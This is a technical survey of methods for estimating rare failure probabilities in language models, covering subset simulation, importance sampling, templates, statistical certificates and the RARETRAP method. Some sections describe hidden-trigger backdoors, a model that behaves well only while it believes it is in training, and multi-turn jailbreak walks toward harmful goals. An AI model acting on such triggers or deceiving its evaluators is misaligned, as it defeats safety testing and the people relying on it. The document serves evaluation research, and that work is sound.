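Poor intermediate thresholds can produce a wrong answer with no obvious sign of trouble. In one example, *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often small random changes to images of handwritten digits made an image classifier misread the digit. Testing one million random changes per image gave a reference probability that averaged about 0.0040 over 100 images. An older version of subset simulation, with settings from earlier work, gave an average of about 0.0096.

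Wang and colleagues attribute the error to an intermediate threshold that was too loose, which meant the procedure counted outcomes as failures too readily and finished early. It used about 447,000 evaluations, compared with 661,000 to 715,000 for the competing methods, so it would have looked more efficient to anyone who didn't have the reference value.

SCARCE replaces the hand-made severity score with one derived from examples. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close that list is to those of known failures. The five best versions gave average estimates between 0.00402 and 0.00403. The improvement is large, but the test was fairly easy. At a probability of 0.004, Beck and Zuev's formula gives subset simulation an advantage of only about 1.3 times over direct sampling. SCARCE also needs labelled examples of failures, which an evaluator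 won't have for a behaviour nobody has seen yet.

A score that works in one setting may fail in another. One of the five best scores for digits was wrong by 56.6% on average when Wang and colleagues applied it to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a language model's safety training. A different score was wrong by 2.6%, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%.

Under an assumption about the estimates at each level, Wang and colleagues also prove that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. This bound limits overestimates, but someone deciding whether to release a model would worry more about underestimates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that setting thresholds from the sample introduces a small bias whose direction is not guaranteed.

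### Hidden triggers

A behaviour that depends on one unusual condition may show no warning signs before that condition occurs. In a talk, *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton of ARC describes a hypothetical model that checks every prompt for signs that the year is 2032. If it finds none, it behaves exactly as its developer wants. Otherwise, it does something completely different. An evaluator could change the dates on newspaper articles to 2032, but a capable model might detect the test from other details that don't fit.

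Cryptographic hash functions provide a stricter version. They turn any text into a string of digits that is easy to calculate but hard to work backwards from. If a model misbehaved only when the hash of its prompt began with 40 binary zeros, an evaluator would need about a trillion attempts to find such a prompt. Finding a prompt whose hash began with 39 zeros would not help, because changing a single letter scrambles the whole hash.

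In the Gaussian example, suppose that the system fails when Z is above 5, which has a probability of about 0.0000003. It also fails when a second, independent random number falls in a narrow window, which has a probability of one in 100,000. The severity score is Z, except inside the window, where it jumps to its maximum. A subset simulation run with 1,000 inputs per level takes about 6,400 evaluations and has about a 6% chance of landing in the window. More than nine runs in ten therefore miss it, climb towards Z = 5 and give an estimate about 36 times too low, so repeating the run would usually give a similar answer. Researchers have also constructed less extreme counterexamples in which the shape of the failure region prevents subset simulation from converging to the true probability, according to OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method*, part of the documentation for a statistical software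 library.

Hilton's argument establishes a limit on black-box estimation. Two models could respond identically to every prompt without the trigger, while only one misbehaves when the trigger is present. Until the evaluator sends a prompt containing the trigger, both models give the same responses, so any method that uses only responses must give them the same estimate. Without a clue about what the trigger is, the evaluator can do no better than the 3/n bound from direct sampling.

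This may not be true of most rare behaviour. A model that sometimes writes 20,000-token answers may write 5,000-token answers more often, and the prompts that produce long answers may resemble each other. Black-box methods can use these patterns. Evaluators would have to test whether threats, destructive actions by agents and other severe behaviours each have similar near misses.

The argument also leaves open whether access to internals would solve the problem. The Alignment Research Center gives an example of how it might. In it, an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. Multiplying the probabilities gives an estimate of 10^-40, even though nobody has seen a catastrophic input. But this assumes that the features are independent. If the same phrase activated all 20, the true probability would be 1%. Hilton accepts that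 someone might have to point out a deliberately hidden trigger before a method based on internals could account for it.

In ARC's experiments on small transformers, importance sampling gave better estimates than the methods based on internals. This supports black-box estimation less than it may appear to, because both importance sampling methods, which Hilton calls black-box, used gradients to find tokens that made the target output more likely. An evaluator with only black-box access cannot see those gradients. The best internals-based method used only the model's final layer. It split the activations from each sample into two parts and recombined them across samples, so that n runs of the model stood in for n² runs. These results therefore give little evidence about methods that would trace a trigger through the whole network.

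An evaluator without access to internals can still test for triggers that someone has thought of. If 1% of the prompts in a distribution convincingly appeared to come from 2032, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Making those prompts convincing is harder. Hilton suggests randomising the details nobody can predict, such as the name of the president, in the hope that some combinations will look real to the model.

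## Can evaluators write the distribution themselves?

An evaluator can write a rule for generating prompts and use it as D. Anyone with the rule can then draw prompts from the same distribution and, if the rule is simple enough, calculate each prompt's probability. Researchers have tried rules that produce random tokens, fill-in-the-blank questions and scripted conversations. So far, the more the prompts resemble human writing, the less rare the failures researchers have managed to measure.

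### Independent tokens

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the full account of ARC's experiments on small transformers. They fixed the length of the prompt and gave each position its own list of tokens, with a probability for each token. Drawing a prompt means picking a token for each position without regard to the others, so the probability of a prompt x with k tokens is

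D(x) = D₁(x₁) · D₂(x₂) · … · D_k(x_k).

This makes the estimation methods easy to apply. An evaluator can compute D(x) by multiplying the token probabilities, and can move to a nearby prompt by redrawing one token from the list for its position. Redrawing this way preserves the distribution exactly.

The eight distributions they tested produce prompts of 21 to 34 tokens. One uses English words and punctuation at roughly their normal frequencies, another uses tokens from Python code and always ends with a colon, and a third uses hexadecimal digits. A sample from the English one contains the words "is invent School not found from cm an in one to". The words follow no grammar, so the prompt contains no request.

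The behaviour was just as simple. It occurred when one particular token became the model's most probable next token. Wu and Hilton drew 2^32 prompts (about 4.3 billion) for each model and distribution to establish the true probabilities, then usually picked 256 rare tokens as targets.

They compared four methods. Two use importance sampling, with gradients to find tokens that raise the target's logit, which is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The simpler of these adjusts each position's list of tokens separately, so it misses pairs of tokens that matter only in combination. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, replacing one token at a time, so it can find these pairs. Of the remaining two methods, one recombines activations from ordinary samples, as described earlier, and the other fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's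 logit and the highest logit. Neither searches for a prompt that triggers the event.

If the true probability is p and the estimate is e, the loss is p/e − ln(p/e) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. The table gives averages over the eight distributions.

| Method | Access it needs | Loss, one-layer model | Loss, four-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | None | 2.49 | 2.62 |
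| Bell curve | Logits | 2.36 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | Activations and final-layer weights | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each position separately | Gradients | 1.37 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | Gradients | 1.55 | 1.48 |

Even the best method was rough, since a loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high. The ranking of the methods also depended on the distribution. On the four-layer model, the random walk had a loss of only 0.55 for prompts that pair letters with words, as in "A for American". For Spanish tokens its loss was 2.19, worse than the simpler version's 1.66.

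None of the four methods works with black-box access, because an evaluator who sees only the chosen token learns whether it was the target but not how close the target came to being chosen. The input distribution is not the obstacle, since redrawing tokens is the kind of move that subset simulation needs.

The loss becomes infinite when the estimate is zero, and importance sampling returns zero whenever it fails to find a triggering prompt. Wu and Hilton avoided this by passing each method's estimates through a fitted curve that turns zeros into small positive numbers. Fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which an evaluator testing a real model would not have.

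Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a loss that stays finite at zero:

∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = e.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and α sets the relative penalty for underestimates and overestimates. At α = 1.5, the loss is about the same for an estimate ten times too low as for one ten times too high. Above 1.5, the loss is larger for the low estimate. Setting α to 2 and ε to 0 gives Wu and Hilton's loss.

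Parulekar and Liu also introduced an estimator that applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of prompts. Just before its last step, each of these small models represents the prompt as 512 numbers, which can change gradually, unlike tokens. The method fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations that ordinary prompts produce. It then raises a threshold on the difference between the target's score and the highest other score until the target scores highest. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it replaces the prompt distribution with one fitted to activations. Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any prompt.

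Without the fitted curve, the importance sampling methods often gave zero for the rarest targets. Recombining activations avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest targets. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its accuracy varied more from one target to the next. At α = 1.5, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. At α = 2, recombination did better than splitting because its errors were mostly overestimates, which the loss penalises less than underestimates. An evaluator checking for catastrophic behaviour might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

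The reference values are themselves imprecise at the lowest probabilities. An event with a probability of 10^-9 occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion draws, which gives a relative error of about 48%. Still, these are the rarest events in any of the experiments with hand-written distributions, and researchers could measure them only because the models were tiny and the prompts were nonsense.

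### Templates

A template is a sentence with blanks, and filling the blanks at random gives a distribution over prompts that make sense. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) built nine templates from school maths problems. Five nines means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. In one template, a person juggles some number of balls, a fraction of them are golf balls, a fraction of the golf balls are blue, and the question is how many blue golf balls there are. The blanks hold names, places, numbers and fractions, and a formula gives the correct answer. Each template has about 100,000 equally probable versions.

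The researchers tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They sampled several answers to each question and counted a failure when the most common answer was wrong or there was a tie.

The failures clustered around particular input values. On the juggling template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, one of 31 possible fractions. Given 168 balls, half of them golf balls, the model correctly got 84 golf balls but then calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a template about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the ratio had a 1 for cups of water. Qwen tended to treat these questions as conversions from cups to teaspoons.

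Clustering suits the cross-entropy method, which can learn to draw failure-prone values more often. Kim and colleagues ran ten rounds of 500 to 100,000 questions each, and after each round they shifted the probabilities for every blank towards the values found in failing questions. They drew 10% to 50% of the final sample from the original distribution, which keeps every version of the question possible and stops any importance weight from growing too large. The method requires only the model's answers, so it works with black-box access.

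For Gemini on one template, the method needed 156 times fewer inferences than uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval, but that result is an outlier. Across the 17 combinations of model and template with the most answers per question, the median reduction at the 10% setting was about 4.6-fold, and one combination showed no reduction. The 156-fold figure also depends on taking the majority of 16 answers, since with four answers the reduction for the same model and template was 1.06-fold. Voting removes occasional slips and leaves the errors that a model makes consistently, which are easier to target. The researchers counted each question as one inference however many answers they sampled, so the 16-answer figures involve 16 times as many responses as counted inferences.

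On a template about fish, again with 16 answers per question, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of questions and Qwen on 0.0614%. Both models are more than 99.9% accurate on this template, so an ordinary test of a few hundred questions would probably not separate them. The margins of error were about 0.002 percentage points, so the difference is real for this distribution, but it does not describe maths questions generally. Qwen had no recorded failures on one template, and on the other eight its failure rate ranged from 0.02% (sugar) to 7.2% (dice). The choice of template affected the result far more than the choice between these two models. A user who asks once also gets a single answer rather than a vote, and with only four answers per question, Qwen's failure rate on the fish template was already 0.15%.

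Despite the paper's title, none of the non-zero estimates reaches five nines. The lowest is a failure rate of 0.017%, 17 times the five-nines rate. Kim and colleagues left out nine of the 27 combinations of model and template because they saw no failures in about 100,000 questions. From a million draws without a failure, they give these nine an upper bound of 0.00053%, which would put them beyond five nines. But those draws reused stored answers, so they contain less information than a million fresh ones.

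The excluded cases are the ones that most resemble a rare severe behaviour. When the method can see only whether each answer failed, it cannot improve its proposal until a round contains a failure. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, a round of 100,000 questions would contain only one failure on average. At one in a million, ten such rounds would usually contain at most one. The method makes estimates more precise once direct sampling has found failures, but it does little to help find them.

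Kim and colleagues want to extend the approach to areas such as safety guardrails and medical questions. An evaluator could write a template for a request to tidy up files and vary the folders and deadlines. But no formula would give the right answer, so a judge model would have to score each response. It is also unclear whether threats or destructive commands would cluster on single values as arithmetic mistakes do.

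### Certificates for prompts and conversations

Software engineers sometimes prove that a program behaves correctly on every input that meets a specification. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, point out that existing tools for proving this about neural networks need access to the network's internals and become too imprecise for large models. They instead issue a statistical certificate, which gives upper and lower limits on the probability of acceptable behaviour under a stated prompt distribution.

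Their distribution begins with a fixed set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. A random prefix goes in front of every prompt in the set, and a detector checks whether the model's responses show bias between the groups. The simplest prefix is a string of tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, as in the independent-token experiments, but here a real question follows it. A second kind is a well-known jailbreak with instructions from other jailbreaks inserted at random points and some tokens replaced with random ones. Both kinds need only black-box access. A third kind adds small random changes to a jailbreak's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens in the model, and works only on models with downloadable weights.

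Each random prefix gives one trial, and the outcome is either biased or unbiased. Chaudhary and colleagues count the outcomes over independent trials and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval. At 95% confidence, at least 95% of intervals produced this way would contain the true probability. The interval accounts for chance in the prefixes and in the model's sampling, but not for mistakes by the bias detector. It also applies only to these questions with this kind of prefix, which is why they describe their specifications as local.

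Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) extended certificates to conversations in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* They started with harmful goals from a standard safety test, such as learning to make an explosive, and had three language models write milder questions related to each goal. For an explosive, the questions might concern Alfred Nobel's life and methods. They kept 100 questions per goal and linked pairs that were similar in meaning without being near-duplicates. A conversation is a random walk through the linked questions that never repeats a question. With 100 questions, there are about nine billion possible sequences of five.

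They used four versions of the walk:

- One picks questions at random, ignoring the links, and sometimes adds a jailbreak.
- One follows the links.
- One follows the links but must end on a question close to the harmful goal.
- One adapts to the model, tending to move closer to the goal after an answer and further away after a refusal.

For each goal and version, the researchers ran 50 conversations and had GPT-4o judge whether any response revealed the harmful information. In the cybercrime scenarios, the median interval for DeepSeek-R1 was 72.1% to 93.5% under random questions with jailbreaks and 47.2% to 75.3% when the questions followed the links. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, it was 8.6% to 31.4% under random questions with jailbreaks and 31.8% to 60.7% under the adaptive walk, so a certificate based only on the first version would have made the model look much safer. The adaptive walk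 also makes models harder to compare, because a model that refuses more often receives different questions.

The lowest median interval, for Amazon's Nova Premier in cybercrime scenarios, ran from 0% to 7.1%. This is the Clopper–Pearson interval for 50 conversations without a failure, so even a perfectly safe model could not have done better. A model that failed in one conversation in 20 would have about an 8% chance of passing all 50. *Lumos* (2025) includes a specification for three-turn conversations with 1,000 samples, which lowers the best possible upper limit to about 0.37%. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3.7 million conversations without a failure for every goal and every version of the walk.

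Importance sampling might reduce that number, since an evaluator can calculate the probability of each sequence of randomly chosen questions, but the certificates described here use direct sampling. They also cover only conversations that revolve around a harmful goal. A 70% failure rate therefore describes what happens when someone keeps pushing, and doesn't measure how often the model would produce the same material for ordinary users who never asked about it.

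Some researchers avoid choosing a distribution by considering the worst case. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) look for a lower bound on the probability that a conversation stays safe when an attacker can make any small change to a reference message, up to five character edits in their main experiments. The formal guarantee therefore covers odd spellings but not a rewording of the request. It also weakens as the conversation gets longer. If the worst-case probability of staying safe is 95% per turn, multiplying gives only about 60% over ten turns. Their refinements slow this decline, but the guarantee is still far too weak to establish a failure rate of one in a million.

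### A generator with a fixed instruction

Wu and Hilton suggest another way to move beyond independent tokens, which is to let a second model write the prompts. Suppose an evaluator gives a language model a fixed instruction, such as "Write a message that someone might send to an AI assistant", and samples at temperature 1.0. The probability of getting a particular prompt x is

G(x) = Π P(xᵢ | instruction, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), multiplied over all tokens in x, including the one that marks its end.

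The generator computes each of these factors as it writes. An evaluator who generates prompts with an open model can therefore record each prompt's exact probability, even with only black-box access to the model under test. Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo already use language models to assign probabilities to text in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024). They measure a conversation's complexity as the negative logarithm of its probability, which they calculate with GPT-2, GPT-3 and LLaMA 2.

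Drawing prompts from the generator is easy, and others can repeat the draws if the evaluator publishes the generator's weights, the instruction, the sampling settings and the random seed. Moving to a nearby prompt is harder than with independent tokens, because changing a word in the middle may leave the rest of the sentence no longer fitting, which can make the whole prompt much less probable. The evaluator could instead keep the opening and have the generator write a new ending. This preserves the distribution as long as the choice of where to cut does not depend on the text, but if the cut is early, the new prompt may have little in common with the original.

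Wu and Hilton did not test a generator, but ARC expects the two methods that extrapolate from activations or logits to work with one unchanged, because they need only samples. The importance sampling methods would need adapting, and the version that treats each position separately depends by definition on tokens being independent.

A generator can write fluent prompts on any subject, which templates and scripted walks cannot do. But how often each kind of prompt appears depends on the generator's training and the evaluator's instruction. A generator trained to be polite and helpful may write clearer and friendlier messages than real users do, and may refuse to write hostile ones. The instruction reflects the evaluator's idea of a user. Asking for messages from "someone who needs help at work" would produce different prompts, and probably a different failure rate, than asking for messages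 from "someone who is upset".

Two reasonable generators can also assign very different probabilities to the same prompt. If one gives each token a probability 10% higher than the other does, it gives a 40-token prompt about 45 times the probability. Many systems also discard the least probable tokens at each step. Kim and colleagues, for example, ran Qwen keeping only the tokens that made up the top 80% of the probability. A generator with that setting could never write many of the unusual prompts that an evaluator most wants to test.

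Some evaluators have a model write a fixed list of questions, as Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues did with their 100 questions per goal. Jones and colleagues also start their forecasts from model-written queries. A fixed list is easy to share, but it gives zero probability to any question the generator did not write. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues' framework also allows a second model to rewrite questions during the conversation, if the evaluator treats that model as part of the attack.

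Wu and Hilton suggest a more ambitious use for written distributions: catching a model that behaves well only while it believes it is in training. An evaluator could make the distribution wide enough to give some probability, however small, to every input the model might receive after release, then estimate whether the model ever does something catastrophic. Such a wide distribution would include a lot of nonsense, so the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a well-behaved model could not meet it by accident.

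Checking that a generator is realistic is hard for the same reason that counting rare failures is hard. If an evaluator reads 1,000 generated prompts and finds nothing odd, then by the 3/n rule, up to about 0.3% of the generator's output could still be odd. A tail probability of one in a million could come entirely from that 0.3%.

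## Can a second language model supply the distribution?

A second model can supply a prompt distribution without writing any prompts. In September 2026, Eshra and colleagues published RARETRAP, a method that uses only the second model's token embeddings. It turns 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt, then applies subset simulation to those numbers. They call the second model the surrogate and the model under test the target.

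A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it in the model. The list often has several thousand entries and can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, found that the embeddings of different models often have similar relative orientations, and that some tokens cluster with others of related meaning. This gives some reason to expect that prompts built from neighbouring tokens in one model's space will have similar effects on another model.

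### From random numbers to text

The evaluator fixes a surrogate and a set of random matrices, then generates each prompt as follows:

1. Draw a list z of 200 independent numbers from the standard Gaussian distribution.
2. Make 40 copies of z, one for each position in the prompt, and apply a different fixed rotation to each copy.
3. Use a fixed random projection to place each rotated copy in the surrogate's embedding space.
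4. Stretch the results along the directions in which the surrogate's embeddings vary most, and add the average embedding.
5. At each position, choose the token whose embedding is nearest to the resulting point.
6. Join the 40 tokens into text and send it to the target.

Steps 2 to 4 give the point for position ℓ as

e_ℓ(z) = μ + C^(1/2) Q R_ℓ z,

where R_ℓ is the rotation for that position, Q is the projection, C is the covariance of the surrogate's embeddings (a table of how their coordinates vary together) and μ is their average. Without separate rotations, all 40 positions would get the same token.

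A tiny version without the stretching shows the kind of distribution this produces. In it, z is a single number, the prompt has two positions, and the vocabulary is "red" at −2, "and" at 0 and "blue" at 2. The second position flips the sign of z. If z is 1.3, choosing the nearest tokens gives "blue red". Any z between −1 and 1 gives "and and", which has a probability of about 0.68. "Blue red" and "red blue" each have a probability of about 0.16, and "blue blue" can never occur. A small change in z usually leaves the prompt unchanged, but near 1 or −1 it can change the words.

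The real map works the same way, in 200 dimensions. A prompt's probability is the share of the Gaussian distribution that the map turns into that prompt. This defines the probability exactly, although no simple formula gives its value. Subset simulation does not need one, because it works with z. Every token position depends on all 200 numbers in z, so a single move in z may change several tokens or none.

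Anyone with the surrogate's weights and the same random matrices can reproduce the distribution. Naming the surrogate is not enough, because new matrices give a different distribution. The target can remain a black box because it receives ordinary text, which it splits into tokens using its own vocabulary.

The distribution leaves out most ordinary prompts because every prompt must fill all 40 positions. A shorter prompt, such as "How do I boil an egg?", has a probability of zero. The map also favours tokens near the centre of the embedding space. Eshra and colleagues show that projecting from D dimensions into E dimensions shrinks the expected covariance to D/E of its original size. With 200 random numbers (D) and embeddings of 4,096 numbers (E), that is about 5%, so a typical point is about 22% as far from the average as a typical token is. Multiplying the deviations by √(E/D) would undo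 the shrinkage on average, but the researchers leave tests of different scales to future work.

### One estimate, level by level

Eshra and colleagues tested for over-generation (at least 20,000 tokens) and degenerate repetition (a repetition score of at least 0.99). They cut responses off at 20,003 tokens in the over-generation runs.

The two behaviours overlap, but either can occur alone. One response from Qwen3.5-9B reached the length limit with a repetition score of 0.9899, just below the threshold. GPT-OSS-20B passed the repetition threshold in a 636-token response that mostly repeated the word "Short" and then asked the user to clarify.

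For over-generation by Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, with the small model Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the run went as follows:

| Sample | New evaluations | Length that the longest 10% reached |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts drawn from the reference distribution | 1,000 | 637 tokens |
| Prompts with responses of at least 637 tokens | 900 | 1,267 tokens |
| Prompts with responses of at least 1,267 tokens | 900 | Target reached |

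In the last sample, 93% of the responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.0093, from 2,800 evaluations. Most responses that passed 1,267 tokens therefore ran on until the software cut them off at 20,000.

For an event this common, direct sampling is at least as accurate as the staged run. With 2,800 prompts, its relative error would be about 20%, compared with about 27% for the staged run after allowing for correlation within its chains. But at a probability of 0.000335, 3,700 direct draws would yield about one failure on average, while a staged run of the same size would have a relative error of roughly 34%.

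### Results across models

The table gives the estimates for the ten models with downloadable weights. In the "own" columns, each target served as its own surrogate, so each model received prompts from a different distribution. The Qwen3-0.6B columns use that model as the surrogate for every target. Eshra and colleagues did not use the two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, as their own surrogates.

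| Target | Over-generation, own | Over-generation, Qwen3-0.6B | Repetition, own | Repetition, Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.995 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.445 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.160 | 0.455 | 0.225 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0191 | 0.0904 | 0.0267 | 0.0735 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | – | 0.0721 | – | 0.0496 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.305 | 0.0182 | 0.485 | 0.0636 |
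| OLMo-3-7B | 0.00385 | 0.0163 | 0.00727 | 0.0231 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.545 | 0.0093 | 0.575 | 0.0177 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.00331 | 0.00394 | 0.00041 | 0.00605 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | – | 0.00131 | – | 0.0573 |

The paper's text gives the range for over-generation under the common surrogate as 0.0039 to 1.0, but its results for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning include a rate of 0.0013. That model had the lowest rate of over-generation and the sixth-highest rate of repetition. In one of its responses, over 14,000 tokens of mostly repetitive reasoning came before a short, sensible answer. A user who saw only the answer would not have noticed the failure, but the extra tokens would still have cost money to generate.

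Greedy decoding probably raised some of these figures. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several open reasoning models, including Phi-4-reasoning, on problems from a high-school maths contest. All looped at low temperatures, and one small model looped in 30% of its greedy responses. Phi-4-reasoning's 200 failures in 200 prompts may therefore overstate how often it fails at ordinary sampling settings, even on the same prompts.

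Eshra and colleagues also tested two commercial models for over-generation, using Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on its "xhigh" reasoning setting, they estimated a probability of 0.0131 after 1,900 evaluations. In nearly every response that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used all the allowed tokens, so the user would have received no text. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, they estimated 0.000335 at high reasoning effort and 0.000233 at medium effort, where they lowered the threshold to 6,000 tokens. Each Sonnet run took 3,700 evaluations.

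The commercial models used their providers' default sampling, so these probabilities reflect randomness in both the prompt and the response. Sonnet's estimate also depends on a safety filter, which blocked 73% of the prompts drawn from the reference distribution. If a blocked prompt can never count as a failure, the failure rate among the remaining 27% was about 0.0012. GPT-5.4's estimate is 39 times Sonnet's overall estimate, but about 11 times this adjusted rate. Sonnet's overall estimate describes the service a customer would use, including the filter, but would be misleading as a measure of how reliably the model itself stops.

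### How far into the tail?

Most of these events were not very rare. In 16 of the 40 runs on downloadable models, at least 20 of the first 200 prompts caused a failure, so Eshra and colleagues just counted the failures. Another 13 runs gave estimates of 1% or more. Only two of the 40 estimates were below one in a thousand. In the other 38 runs, a first sample of 1,000 prompts would contain at least one failure on average, so subset simulation rarely had to find a behaviour that the first sample had missed.

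The Sonnet runs are a better test of that ability. At a failure probability of 0.000335, the first 1,000 prompts have about a 72% chance of containing no failures. Checking the 0.000335 estimate to within 10% by direct sampling would take about 300,000 model calls. The smallest probability in the RARETRAP experiments is about one in 4,300.

Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four settings, two for each behaviour, and ran it five times in each. In all four, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling, as did most estimates from individual runs. This agreement supports the implementation at those probabilities, and they claim accuracy only in that range. They expect that adding levels would extend the method to rarer events, but have not tested whether the estimates would remain accurate.

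They also report that responses became more severe at every level. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the median length rose from 375 tokens in the first sample to 739 in the second and to the 20,003-token limit in the third. The increase is weak evidence that the search works well, because the procedure accepts a new prompt only if its response passes the current threshold.

A separate test raised the length threshold to between 32,768 and 100,000 tokens. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 still had an estimated probability of 0.015 at 100,000 tokens, which suggests that its runaway responses seldom stop by themselves. However, its estimate at 20,000 tokens was only 0.0093, and under a single distribution the true probability cannot rise with the threshold. Qwen3-14B shows the same pattern, with 0.0076 at 32,768 tokens and 0.0039 at 20,000. Sampling error or a new set of random matrices could explain much of both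 differences, so a twofold difference between two of these estimates means little.

### Tied and misleading scores

Subset simulation assumes that exactly 10% of a sample passes each intermediate threshold. Response lengths are whole numbers, so ties can break this assumption. Suppose 60 of 1,000 responses are longer than 275 tokens and another 140 are exactly 275 tokens. The hundredth-longest response then has 275 tokens, and 200 responses meet that threshold. RARETRAP would still record a factor of 0.1 instead of 0.2, which would halve the final estimate.

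Ties can also stop the procedure from progressing. In one run on Qwen3-14B, with its own embeddings and 100 random numbers instead of 200, two successive thresholds were both 275 tokens. All the responses in the second sample were at least 275 tokens long, so at least nine in ten were exactly that long. The correct factor for that step was 1, and a factor of 0.1 would have made the estimate ten times too low. Eshra and colleagues list no estimate for this setting after 5,500 evaluations. They acknowledge that ties can bias the result, and say ties can arise when different values of z produce the same prompt or when different prompts produce equally long responses.

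*Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (Walter, 2015) shows that the usual estimator does not converge to the right answer when scores can tie, and derives three unbiased replacements. Two count the repeated values, and the third breaks ties with an extra random number. All three match the usual estimator when there are no ties, so the evaluator doesn't need to know beforehand whether ties will occur.

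A score without ties can still cause subset simulation to miss important failures. In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung (2017) describes a system with two independent Gaussian inputs that fails if the first is above 5 or the second is below −4. The second kind of failure is much more common, and the total probability of failure is about 0.00003. Subset simulation estimates this probability correctly when the score rises steadily towards both kinds. Breitung then changed the score for the second kind so that it stayed almost flat until close to failure, without changing which inputs caused failure. The search moved towards the first kind and gave an estimate about 110 times too low. In another example, with four equally important failure regions, only nine of 50 runs found all four.

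The severe responses that Eshra and colleagues collected include several kinds of failure. Some consist of long, wandering analysis, while others switch abruptly to a single repeated symbol. In one, OLMo-3-7B began by describing the prompt as coded text and ended by repeating a lion emoji until it reached the limit. A search that starts by selecting moderately long responses may favour prompts that produce wandering analysis. If abrupt collapses mostly came from prompts that otherwise got short replies, the search could miss them. This should matter little when both kinds appear in the first sample, as they probably would at a probability of 1%, but it could matter a lot at one in a million.

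Breitung mainly objects that someone who uses only subset simulation cannot tell when this has happened, and recommends checking the result with an unrelated method. Comparing RARETRAP with direct sampling provides that check for common events, but direct sampling takes too many samples to be practical for the rarest ones, which is the reason for using subset simulation.

### Harms with no near misses

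Length and repetition are convenient to measure because every response gets a precise score. Whether an agent deletes a database gives only a yes-or-no score, so when deletions are rare, subset simulation gets stuck at a threshold of zero. A program that multiplied its estimate by 0.1 at each level anyway would report ever smaller probabilities without any evidence.

Correcting for ties removes the false factors but does not help the search. When the score can only be 0 or 1, one of Walter's corrected estimators reduces to the share of failures in the first sample, which is the same estimate direct sampling gives.

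To use RARETRAP for such harms, an evaluator would need a score for near misses. The agent's score might include a few points for listing the database's contents and more for drafting the deletion command. But the score would have to reflect how deletions happen. If the agent usually deletes a database because it mistakes that database for a test copy, a carefully drafted deletion command might be a poor warning sign.

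In SCARCE, Wang and colleagues learned a score from known failures because, they argue, jailbreaks have no natural measure of distance from failure. The score compares the activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, an open model that judges whether text is safe, with its activations for known jailbreaks. Calculating the score requires access to the judge's internals, but the target can stay a black box. RARETRAP accepts any numerical score, so an evaluator could in principle combine the two methods.

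A high score doesn't always mean a real jailbreak, so Wang and colleagues correct the result. If A is the event that the score is high and T is a real jailbreak, then

Pr[T] = Pr[A] × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring cases that are real jailbreaks, and recall is the share of real jailbreaks that score highly. If precision is 60% and recall is 80%, the evaluator multiplies the probability of a high score by 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Wang and colleagues refitted this correction for a second style of attack, and the average error was 2.93%.

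The correction requires labelled failures, although RARETRAP itself does not. It also depends on how common failures are. If real jailbreaks became ten times rarer while harmless text scored highly as often as before, precision would fall sharply. An evaluator would need to measure precision again under the new prompt distribution, after finding and labelling enough of the rare failures. Wang and colleagues reported their accuracy for mixtures in which at least one user in a thousand was an attacker.

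### Changing the surrogate

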